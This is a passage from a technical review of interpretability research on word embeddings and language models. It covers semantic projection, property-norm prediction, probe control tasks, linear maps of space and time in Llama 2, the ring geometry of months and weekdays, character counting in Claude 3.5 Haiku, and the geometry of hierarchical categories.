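| Intelligence | first names 0.65, sports 0.61, professions 0.47, cities 0.18, US states 0.11, animals 0.08 |
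| Cost | US states 0.02, clothing −0.09, cities −0.16 |

The raters agreed too closely for disagreement among them to explain the failures. Grand and colleagues had already dropped four combinations on which people hardly agreed, and in the rest, the average ratings from one half of the raters typically correlated at 0.94 with those from the other half. A few obvious cases, such as whales and mice, don't explain the successes either. Without the ten items with the most extreme ratings, the median correlation of the 32 successful combinations was still 0.47, down from 0.61. The method did need words for both ends of the line, since the median correlation was 0.06 with only the "large" words or only the "small" words.

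Big animals are mostly heavy, so vectors that allow a good ranking of animals by size (0.67) should also allow a fair ranking by weight, but the weight line scored 0.07. The problem is probably the line rather than the animals' vectors. The line is based on the difference between words such as "heavy" and "light", which also describe rain, traffic, music and lamps, so that difference may have little to do with physical weight. A low score therefore doesn't show that the vectors lack the property.

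### Dependence on the anchor words

Anchors, the words that define a line's ends, matter as much here as word lists do in tests for stereotypes. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, note that researchers have mostly picked anchors ad hoc, though the choice strongly affects the result. Grand and colleagues' lines placed bees and ants too high on size, and tights and stockings too high on wealth.

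Erk and Apidianaki corrected the lines with human ratings. If people rate the danger of a dolphin at 2.1 and that of a tiger at 4.9, they look for a direction f such that

w·f ≈ c·(rating of w) + b

for all the rated words, where c and b are constants. They also keep f close to the original anchors. The adjusted lines predicted ratings markedly better, especially where the anchors alone had done badly. In those cases, the vectors held more information about the property than the anchors had recovered.

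Erk and Apidianaki scored their lines on words left out of the fitting, because overfitting is a serious risk with vectors of 300 numbers and at most 50 rated items. *Interpretable dimensions support an effect of agentivity and telicity on split intransitivity* (2025) reports that their method "flounders" without an anchor line, so the ratings alone were not enough to find a good direction.

Another approach takes the anchors from the category itself. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tests a language model on the same 52 combinations, using a size line for animals that runs from "ant" to "whale". This avoids ambiguous adjectives, but someone has to specify which animals are the smallest and largest.

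Even well-chosen anchors may not isolate one property. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, 2025) applied projection to the vectors that Google's Gemma 3 models look up for each word before processing any context. They built 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, each from ten pairs of opposites, and compared the projections of 301 words with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. But the scales overlapped so much that three dimensions together accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation in the projections, compared with the 11% expected if the scales were unrelated. The largest of the three ran from bad to good.

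People's ratings overlap in the same way, since people tend to rate soft things as kind and strong things as big. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the vectors to reduce the overlap, the average correlation with the ratings fell by about 20%. The overlap is therefore part of how people use these words, but because of it, a word can also get the right score for kindness just by having positive associations in general.

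Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whether the models use these positions. They shifted a word's vector by 35% of its length along one scale and had the model choose which of two opposites was associated with the word. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to choose "kind". These side effects grew with the cosine between the two scales, and in the smallest model they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. A model's answers thus depend on a word's position on these scales, but moving the word along one scale can also change the answers about another.

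### Predicting lists of properties

The other common method uses lists of properties that people have given for each thing, such as "has wings" or "is edible". Researchers train a mapping from embeddings to these lists and test it on words held out of training. If it predicts the properties well, they usually conclude that the embeddings encode those properties.

Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, tested that inference with BERT's input vectors and three collections of properties. The McRae collection (541 things and 2,526 properties) and the Buchanan collection (4,436 words) record only which properties people named. For the Binder collection, people rated 534 words on 62 properties, such as how strongly "sun" goes with "bright". The two usual mappings, a linear one called partial least squares regression and a small neural network, both compress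 each vector (to 25 numbers for McRae) before making predictions. Their results were almost the same, so the table gives only those of the linear mapping.

For McRae and Buchanan, the score is an F1 score, from 0 to 1, that compares the ten properties the mapping ranks highest with the real list. It combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of real properties found. For Binder, the score is a rank correlation.

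| Predicted | From | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real properties | BERT | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real properties | The same properties | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Properties assigned at random | BERT | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Properties assigned at random | The same random properties | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Random numbers | BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Differences in word length | BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

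The second row is an upper bound because its input is the list of properties itself, and even then the mapping scores only 0.27 on McRae. One reason is that 67% of the McRae properties each belong to only one thing, so when that thing is in the test set, the training set contains no example of the property. BERT's 0.25 is therefore close to the most this method can give. These results do not show that BERT lacks most of the properties, or that it represents the McRae properties (0.25) better than the Buchanan ones (0.18).

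The score in the third row may come from predicting the most common properties for every word. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead take it to mean that the mapping can learn random properties to some degree. But if properties are assigned to words at random, a word's vector can't help to predict them for a word outside the training set. Predicting the most common properties would still work if the random assignment left some more common than others. It probably did, because ten blind guesses among 2,526 equally common properties would score less than 0.01. If this explanation is right, 0.10 is roughly the score a mapping would get without using the word's vector, and the remaining 0.15 depends on the vectors.

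The most damaging result is in the last row, where Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced each Binder rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the property. "Bright" has three more letters than "sun", so the value is 3. BERT predicted these meaningless numbers with a correlation of 0.71, which is not significantly different from the 0.74 for real ratings. The researchers suggest that this is due to the many ties in the ranking. Another possible reason is that the ranking is similar for most words, since a long property name differs in length from nearly all of them. In either case, a correlation above 0.7 on this collection doesn't require the embeddings to contain the rated properties.

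In a further test, they gave each thing in the McRae collection random category labels, so that a raven might be a fruit, a musical instrument and a building instead of a bird, an animal and a scavenger. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average thing has about 13 properties and only its category labels changed, so the overall score could not have fallen far.

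### Overall similarity or individual properties

Herasimchyk and colleagues then changed the measure. For each word, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours in the real property lists were also among its ten nearest neighbours in the predicted ones. On Binder, the share was 0.56 for real ratings, 0.30 for word lengths and 0.19 for random values. On McRae, it was 0.37, 0.25 and 0.19. This measure separates real ratings from word lengths and random values much better than the earlier one. They conclude that the mappings recover how similar things are overall, not their individual properties.

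A mapping that places ravens near crows and sparrows can predict that a raven has wings, feathers and a beak even if the raven's vector doesn't encode these properties separately. The same mapping would predict that penguins fly. But the neighbour measure assesses whole lists of properties, so it can't show that individual ones are missing. Showing that requires test words for which overall similarity doesn't predict the property.

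Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, had looked for such words. They asked crowdworkers whether a property applied to each word, and included words that resembled the positive examples but lacked the property. They then trained classifiers on word2vec vectors and compared them with a rule that used only closeness to the average vector of the positive examples. The table gives F1 scores. Its last column, calculated from the numbers of positive and negative examples, is the score for answering "yes" for every word.

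| Property | Closeness rule | Best classifier | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is dangerous | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Kills | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Has wheels | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Is made of wood | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Is yellow | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Is red | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens cautiously concluded that embeddings capture properties that affect how things interact with the world, such as danger, better than they capture colours. The last column weakens that contrast, because the classifier for danger beats "always yes" by 0.10 and the one for red beats it by 0.12. Sommerauer and Fokkens point out that the high score for wood is suspect, because many of the negative examples were animals and food, which a classifier can tell from furniture without any information about wood.

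Their individual cases are better evidence. The classifiers labelled the rhinoceros as dangerous but not the giraffe or the zebra. They also labelled cocaine as dangerous, although it lies far from the weapons that dominated the examples, and the neural network correctly labelled an imitation pistol as not dangerous. Overall similarity would not produce these answers, so the embeddings do seem to contain some information about danger, though a few selected cases can't show how much.

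### Control tasks

A flexible probe can succeed by memorizing. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the contextual embeddings of the language model ELMo. They also trained probes on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary was given a random tag. If "dog" drew tag 17, every "dog" in the training and test sentences had tag 17. Grammar doesn't predict these tags, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

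| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large network is nearly as good at the meaningless one, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. The control also changed a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may be slightly ahead in accuracy only because probes can identify individual words more easily there.

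High selectivity is weaker evidence that a representation encodes a property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests. A control task rules out memorization of arbitrary labels, but the probe may still rely on something correlated with the property, and the model may not use the property at all. Low selectivity is also ambiguous. A probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although the paper's other tests had suggested that it was highly selective. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must be due to the probe and not the representation.

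These control tasks don't transfer directly to properties of objects, because "dog" appears many times in a set of sentences but only once in a list of animals. If each animal gets its own random label, no mapping can predict the labels of held-out animals better than chance, so the control adds nothing to ordinary testing on held-out words. A more useful control would give one random label to all birds, another to all fish and so on, to measure how well a probe can do from the category alone. Shuffling the danger ratings among the birds, and separately among the fish, would show whether the probe can distinguish members of the same category.

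*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of control for a different problem. Its probes predict whether an internal state copied from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

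Semantic projection already has some of this protection, because Grand and colleagues compared animals only with animals and cities only with cities. It also has no trained parameters, so it can't memorize labels. But a researcher who tried many sets of anchors and kept the best would be fitting the line by hand. A trained mapping can find a direction that can't be named with a pair of opposites, which helps with properties such as "has wheels". But it will also use categories, common properties or word lengths if these improve its score.

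### Agreement with human ratings

When projections agree with ratings within a category, and shuffled items don't, the vectors contain an ordering like the one people give. The correlation doesn't show which text statistics produce that ordering. "Whale" may often occur near "huge", or the vectors may reflect indirect evidence, such as what people write about ships and oceans. Deleting sentences that mention both an animal and a size word from the training text, as Chiang and colleagues did with countries and capitals, would help separate these explanations.

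The ratings are people's judgments of the objects, not measurements of them. Grand and colleagues labelled the ends of the sliders with the same words they used to build the lines, so the test compares how raters apply "big" and "small" with how writers use them. This is appropriate for studying word meanings, but it wouldn't reveal an error about animals that raters and writers share.

Grand and colleagues also argue that what people store about words must include knowledge about size and danger, because people keep track of which words occur together and these patterns contain that knowledge. But GloVe needed 42 billion words, far more than anyone reads or hears in a lifetime, and people may not store enough of the patterns to recover the same orderings. The researchers add that people blind from birth know which colours are similar, which shows that some knowledge of appearances can come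 from language. But blind people can learn this from what sentences say as well as from which words appear together.

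## Maps, calendars and timelines

Latitudes and dates are measurements, unlike ratings of size or danger, so a probe's predictions of them can be checked against objective values. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used such probes to look for a literal map of the world inside Meta's Llama 2 models. They were testing whether a model trained only to predict text learns superficial statistics or forms a world model, a coherent internal picture of the things the text describes.

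### Probing a language model for places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of places, people, works and events through the model and saved the internal vector at the end of each name. They fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights, and tested it on names left out of the fitting. The scores below are R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the average for every item scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

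| Names | Number | Predicted | R², Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.885 |
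| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.746 |

Larger models scored higher, and replacing the linear probe with a small neural network hardly helped. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models represent space and time linearly and have the "basic ingredients of a world model". They only conjectured that these ingredients belong to a fuller model of how the world works.

They also raised a serious objection to their own result. The vectors might record only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could then learn to assign each country's coordinates to its direction. It would put every place at the centre of its country and score well, even though the model's vectors did not encode where the countries are.

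To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probes. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing gives 0.5. The error rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes put an unseen country in roughly the right direction from the others, but not in the right place. Leaving out a century of historical figures hardly changed the error (0.115 against 0.119), while leaving out a borough of New York raised it from 0.262 to 0.433. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself represents location. A model that encoded continents and regions as well as countries could give the same result without encoding coordinates.

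### The same probes on static vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, examined whether the map requires a language model at all. He fitted the same kind of probe to published GloVe and word2vec vectors for 100 large cities, training it on 80% of the cities and testing it on the rest.

| Predicted | R², GloVe | R², word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude | 0.71 | 0.66 |
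| Longitude | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Average temperature | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Year founded | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Elevation | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Income per person | −2.58 | −0.97 |
| Population | −2.96 | −1.77 |

GloVe and word2vec learn only from word co-occurrence, so probes can recover most of a rough world map without a language model. Dates were harder to recover: for 194 historical figures, the probes predicted birth years with an R² of 0.48 for GloVe and 0.52 for word2vec. They were wrong by about 350 years on average, so they could separate ancient Greeks from Victorians but could not put the Victorians in order of birth.

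Barenholtz then looked for the words that carry the information. A city's similarity to "cold" minus its similarity to "warm" correlated at 0.61 with latitude (presumably distance north, since most of the cities are in the northern hemisphere). GloVe's vectors for warm cities were closer to "dengue", "coconut" and "crocodile", and those for cold cities were closer to "skiing", but also to "chemist" and "violinist". The latitude probe may therefore depend partly on what people write about Europe.

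Country names mattered most. Barenholtz found the 20 main directions spanned by the vectors of 68 country names and removed them from the city vectors. The R² for latitude fell by 0.41, to about 0.30, whereas removing even 105 random directions lowered it by only 0.05. This gives some support to Gurnee and Tegmark's worry about country membership, at least for static vectors. For longitude, removing the country directions lowered R² by 0.14, but removing them together with directions for climate, regions and three other topics lowered it by only 0.08. Removing more directions should not lower the score less, so small differences between these scores mean little when the test set has only about 20 cities.

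The small sample also makes the failures hard to interpret. Barenholtz uses income and population as negative controls, to show that a probe can't extract just any fact about a city. But income varies greatly between countries, and the vectors clearly distinguish countries, so the probe should have had some success at predicting income. An R² of −2.58 means that its squared errors were more than three times as large as if it had always guessed the average, which suggests a badly fitted probe more than missing information. Barenholtz repeated the analysis with ten different divisions of the cities and got stable results for latitude, longitude and temperature, but did not report this check for income or population. The paper acknowledges that a failed probe can't show that the information is missing.

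Llama 2 scored higher than the static vectors on both places and people, but the two studies used different sets of names. Barenholtz argues that this makes the comparison conservative, because a probe trained on 80 cities has less to learn from than one trained on thousands. However, famous cities are easier to locate than the lakes, buildings and small towns in the larger collection. How much the language model adds will remain unknown until someone tests both kinds of vectors on the same places, ideally with whole countries left out of the probe's training data.

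### Why the months form a ring

Barenholtz showed that static vectors contain a map, and Karkada and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why they should. Their one starting assumption is that how often two words for times or places co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between those times or places. The pair January and March should then have the same entry as the pair June and August in M*, the table that word2vec approximately compresses. Physicists call this translation symmetry, because moving both words by the same amount doesn't change the entry. It holds well for months in Wikipedia, where the entries fall roughly exponentially as the interval grows.

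Let C(d) be the table's entry for two months d months apart, counting the shorter way round the year, so d runs from 0 to 6. The coordinates of the month vectors again come from the table's eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a list of scores, and multiplying the table by it returns the same list, scaled by the eigenvalue.

We can check that a wave round the year has this property. Number the months m from 1 to 12 and give month m the score cos(30°·n·m), where n is the number of cycles per year. Multiplying by the table replaces each month's score with a sum of all the scores, weighted by C. The months d places before and after m have the same weight, C(d), and their scores add up to

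cos(30°n(m + d)) + cos(30°n(m − d)) = 2 cos(30°nd) · cos(30°nm).

The last factor is month m's own score, and the rest is the same for every month. Each pair of neighbours therefore contributes a fixed multiple of m's own score, and so does the whole sum. The wave is an eigenvector, with the eigenvalue

λ_n = C(0) + 2[C(1) cos(30°n) + … + C(5) cos(150°n)] + C(6) cos(180°n).

A sine wave with the same number of cycles is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. With one cycle per year, the two waves give month m the coordinates cos(30°m) and sin(30°m), multiplied by the same constant. The months therefore lie on a circle in calendar order, 30° apart.

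But the table has faster waves too, and the ring stands out only if the annual waves have the largest eigenvalues. Suppose C(0) is 1 and C halves with each additional month. The eigenvalues are then:

| Cycles per year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Eigenvalue** | 2.95 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The pattern with no cycles gives every month the same score, so it disappears when researchers subtract the average month. Of the remaining patterns, the annual waves have the largest eigenvalues. They place the months on a ring, with January at (0.50, 0.29), April at (−0.29, 0.50), July at (−0.50, −0.29) and October at (0.29, −0.50). If C were the same for every pair of different months, the symmetry would still hold, but all the waves would have equal eigenvalues and no ring would stand out. The ring therefore requires co-occurrence to be symmetrical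 and to fall gradually as the interval between months grows.

The faster waves bend the ring. In three dimensions the months lie on a saddle-shaped loop, because the third coordinate rises and falls twice a year. Karkada and colleagues also treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, and the 365 dates traced the curves the theory predicts.

### Timelines and maps

Years don't wrap round, so their waves have to fit between two ends. The largest pattern runs roughly from the earliest years to the latest, and the next separates the middle of the period from both ends. Plotting one against the other gives an open curve like a horseshoe. Vectors made from Wikipedia closely follow the predicted curves for 1700 to 2020, except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that these years don't co-occur with their neighbours in the usual way. The kinks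 support the theory because they appear where the symmetry in the text breaks down.

For maps, Karkada and colleagues used the 48 contiguous US states. Because the states are unevenly spaced, no simple formula gives the waves, so the researchers calculated them from a table in which co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance. The largest patterns were slow gradients across the country, and similar ones appeared in static vectors, EmbeddingGemma and Gemma 2 2B. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the months, because the researchers chose the two constants in their table by eye and judged the match by comparing pictures. They also left out Gemma's largest pattern, which mainly picked out states whose names have two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia.

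The theory also explains why linear probes succeed. Latitude increases steadily from south to north, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate this straight line. The slow waves give the line its general slope, and the faster ones correct the details. For evenly spaced points, Karkada and colleagues proved that the squared error falls at least as fast as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of coordinates the probe can use. By these formulas, halving the error takes twice as many coordinates for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

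Gurnee and Tegmark had found something similar in Llama 2. A probe restricted to the leading directions needed only a few of them to put places in nearly the right order, but many more to get their coordinates right. They took this as further evidence that the model represents space explicitly. The theory suggests that vectors shaped by co-occurrence alone would behave in much the same way.

### Why the ring survives deletion

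Removing the co-occurrences between months does not destroy the ring, although in this account the ring seems to depend on them. Karkada and colleagues set every entry for a pair of months to the level expected by chance, then compressed the edited table for 25,000 words into vectors of 1,000 numbers. The months still formed a ring in the right order (leaving aside May, which has a second meaning), and the dot products between their vectors closely matched the original entries.

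The explanation is that the time of year affects far more words than the names of the months. Suppose each seasonal word i is most common at its own time of year, t_i, and that its frequency at time t is its average frequency multiplied by 1 + g(t − t_i). The function g is positive near the word's peak, negative far from it and zero on average. If the season is the only thing linking two words, they co-occur, relative to chance, at the rate

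1 + average over the year of g(t − t_i) · g(t − t_j),

which depends only on the gap between their peaks. The symmetry therefore holds for "ski" and "December", and for "ski" and "beach", as well as for pairs of months. The annual wave runs through all the seasonal words, and its eigenvalue grows in proportion to their number. The deleted block stays the same size, at 144 entries out of 625 million, and barely disturbs the wave. Each month keeps its place because of the company it keeps with all the other seasonal words, much as "king" and "queen" keep their offset when they never appear together.

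This requires compression. Vectors as long as the vocabulary could reproduce the edited table, including its blanks, but shorter vectors keep only the largest patterns, so they fill the blanks with the values that the other words imply.

This experiment edited the table rather than the text. Deleting every sentence that mentions two months would also remove some of the months' co-occurrences with other words, although Chiang and colleagues' results for countries and capitals suggest that most of the structure would survive. The test in which ten seasonal words restored the order of the months, and number words did not, has a different weakness. The researchers chose the seasonal words by how their association with the months varied through the year, which favours words that can restore the ring. The test with the whole vocabulary involved no such choice. Words picked at random also helped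 if there were enough of them, but less than seasonal words did.

### Text as the source of the map

A map made from word counts can be a real map. Someone who has never seen a country can draw a map of it using only a table of distances between its towns, and the map will correctly show which towns lie between which others. Text provides a noisy table of this kind, because people tend to mention nearby places together.

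A language model trained only on text can learn geography only from that text, so tracing its map to the text doesn't count against the map. Gurnee and Tegmark had asked whether models learn superficial statistics or coherent representations, but in this case the two are compatible, because compressing the statistics produces a coherent representation. Barenholtz argues correctly for a narrower point, that a successful linear probe can't show that a model has gone beyond what is already in the co-occurrences. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models, but says that evidence for one would have to exceed what static vectors provide, for example in resolution or in generalizing to new cases.

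The comparison with static vectors also can't settle whether a language model uses its map, because a language model computes with its vectors and GloVe does not. Gurnee and Tegmark took a first step towards testing this. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they found a neuron whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed its activity at different levels, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous work appeared. This shows that the neuron affects answers about dates, but not that the model uses a timeline.

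### Calculating with a ring

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, tested the rings of days and months more directly, with questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has both rings but got only 8 and 10 right, no better than guessing, so having a ring is not enough for a model to calculate with it.

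In the two models that could do the task, Engels and colleagues located the ring in the vector for the named day. They moved the vector's position on the ring from, say, Monday to the ideal point for Thursday, and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for Thursday almost as much as copying the whole vector from a question about Thursday did. So the ring alone carries nearly all the information these models need about the named day. Engels and colleagues concluded that the models use the rings to solve the problems.

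The experiment doesn't show how the models add the two days. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds in base ten, then converts the sum to a month or day. It uses circles for the addition, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12. On the circle of period 10, for example, 4, 14 and 24 share a position because they have the same last digit. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in their layer, perform most of this computation, and switching them off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%.

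The model's mistakes fit this account. Most of its errors on questions about a year or less came when the count passed December, which should be no harder for a model that moves round a ring. In 63% of the tests on month questions that it answered wrongly, the model had computed the correct sum, such as 10 + 20 = 30 for twenty months after October. The findings are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues if the ring identifies the month in the question and the model uses other circles for the addition. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and only questions that count forwards.

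### Between the days of the week

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found signs that the spaces between the days on the ring have meaning, which drawing a ring through seven points does not show by itself. They fitted a smooth curve through Llama 3.1 8B's vectors for the seven days and moved the model's internal state along it. The model's most probable answer passed through the days in order. When they moved the state in a straight line across the ring, the answer jumped between days that are not neighbours. For weekdays, distances along the curve correlated at 0.99 with distances between the model's output probabilities, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances. For months, the correlations were 0.89 along the curve and 0.53 in a straight line.

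Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28, close to the output, where a gradual change in the vector leads almost directly to a gradual change in the probabilities. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) intervened at layer 2 of the same model, before most of its computation, and found that equal steps along the ring had unequal effects. The model's behaviour hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, as if the ring were seven separate positions.

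The model has a usable representation of the time of day, but it isn't in the spaces between days on the ring, where it might be expected. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" moves a day's vector towards the day before and "very late" moves it towards the day after. Gupta and colleagues saw the same shifts, but they were at most 6.3° for explicit clock times, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size. Moving the vector up to halfway towards the next day changed the time the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction off the ring, taken from the difference between early and late times, changed it by one to two hours.

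Prompts that left two days possible didn't fill the gaps between days either, because the vector mostly moved from one day towards the centre of the ring rather than along the ring to the other. Days of the week are an easy case for finding separate positions, though, because there are only seven names, with nothing between them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous quantities such as colour to later work. They also found that the model's scores for the weekday names account for much, but not all, of the step-like pattern.

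### Calculating with a curve

Character counts offer a better example of a model calculating with a shape. In text with lines of fixed width, a language model has to predict where each line will break, but its input is token numbers that don't show how long the words are. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. The average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of its variation takes six dimensions. A linear probe still predicts the number of characters so far in the line with an R² of 0.985, so a high score doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

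Removing those dimensions worsened the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count in one prompt with a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Like the weekday experiments, these experiments show that the model uses the information. Gurnee and colleagues also traced how it uses the curve's shape.

The model stores the width of earlier lines on a second curve, and compares the current line's count with that width to tell whether the line is nearly full. Certain attention heads, the components that compare one position in the text with another, rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The rotation raises the cosine between the best-matching points on the two curves from about 0.25 to nearly 1. A head therefore responds strongly when the count is a little below the width, whatever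 the width is. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.

This calculation would not work if the model stored each number along a straight line, because the product of a count and a width would keep growing with the count instead of peaking when the two nearly match. With curves, the model can rotate them so that the dot product is largest at a chosen gap between the count and the width. In the last step, the model represents the space left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary to average vectors and applied it to individual ones, it identified the correct line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

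## Categories and hierarchies as geometric shapes

Months can be arranged in a ring and years along a line because they have an order. Categories such as mammals, birds and fish have no such order, but they nest, since every bird is an animal and every animal is an organism. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) proposed that language models represent this nesting with right angles, so that the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a second vector perpendicular to it. They also proposed that sibling categories such as mammals, birds and fish form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and so on.

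Critics soon found the same right angles and triangles in made-up categories. Park and colleagues then added controls, and other researchers looked for an explanation in the statistics of text.

### What a vector for "animal" should do

The proposal concerns a language model's last step, which computes the dot product of the context vector with each token's unembedding vector. A token with a larger dot product is more likely to come next. If adding a vector v to the context vector makes the next word more likely to name an animal, v is a candidate for the vector of "animal".

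Park and colleagues add a strict condition: v must not change anything else, including the relative chances of different animals. Adding v to the context multiplies the odds of "dog" against "cat" by

exp( v·(g(dog) − g(cat)) ),

where g(dog) is the unembedding vector for "dog". The odds stay the same only if v·g(dog) equals v·g(cat). Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with v, and by the same reasoning, so must every word that doesn't name an animal. Park and colleagues choose the origin of the space so that the dot product is zero for the other words, and the length of v so that it is ‖v‖² for the animal words. The ratio v·g/‖v‖² is then 1 for every animal word and 0 for every other word.

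One category is subordinate to another if all its words also belong to the other, as the words for birds belong to the words for animals. For such a pair, the theory predicts that

v_animal · (v_bird − v_animal) = 0.

The right angle between v_animal and v_bird − v_animal is easiest to explain if v_bird is the average of the vectors for bird words. Each bird word is also an animal word, so its vector's dot product with v_animal is ‖v_animal‖². The average has the same dot product, so (v_bird − v_animal)·v_animal = ‖v_animal‖² − ‖v_animal‖² = 0. The theory also predicts a right angle between v_animal and the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "mammal".

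The general proof relies on a way of measuring angles, not on averages. Under this measure, concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes, are perpendicular. Park and colleagues estimate the measure by whitening the unembedding vectors. They apply the opposite transformation to the context vectors, so the model's predictions stay the same.

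The argument for the simplex also assumes that the model should be able to give mammals, birds and fish any probabilities. Such a model could make fish more likely without changing the odds of birds against mammals. If the three vectors lay on one line, no movement along that line could do this, so they must form a triangle.

These results describe how the vectors must be arranged if a model has vectors that meet the strict condition. Only measurement can show whether a model has such vectors.

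### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues took their hierarchy from WordNet, a database that links English words by the relation "is a kind of". Their main model was Google's Gemma 2B, a predecessor of Gemma 2 2B. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and uses vectors of 2,048 numbers. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, looking for a direction along which those words have a high average and little spread. For the other 30%, the ratio v·g/‖v‖² was near 1, while for random words it was near 0, as the theory predicts. When they shuffled which vector belonged to which word, the ratio for the held-out words fell to near 0. The predicted right angles also appeared across the noun hierarchy, and results for Meta's Llama 3 8B were very similar.

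In another test, they added the difference between two broad categories to the context vector and calculated how the log-odds between words changed. The table gives the mean change and standard deviation over all pairs of words, first for the broad categories and then for two narrower ones.

| Difference added | Change between the broad categories | Narrower categories | Change between the narrower categories |
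|---|---|---|---|
| from plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal, reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| from fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal, food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| from scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete, player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. The average change between mammals and reptiles is close to zero, so the strict condition holds on average. It does not hold for every pair of words, because a standard deviation of 1.22 means that the odds between many pairs changed by a factor of three or more.

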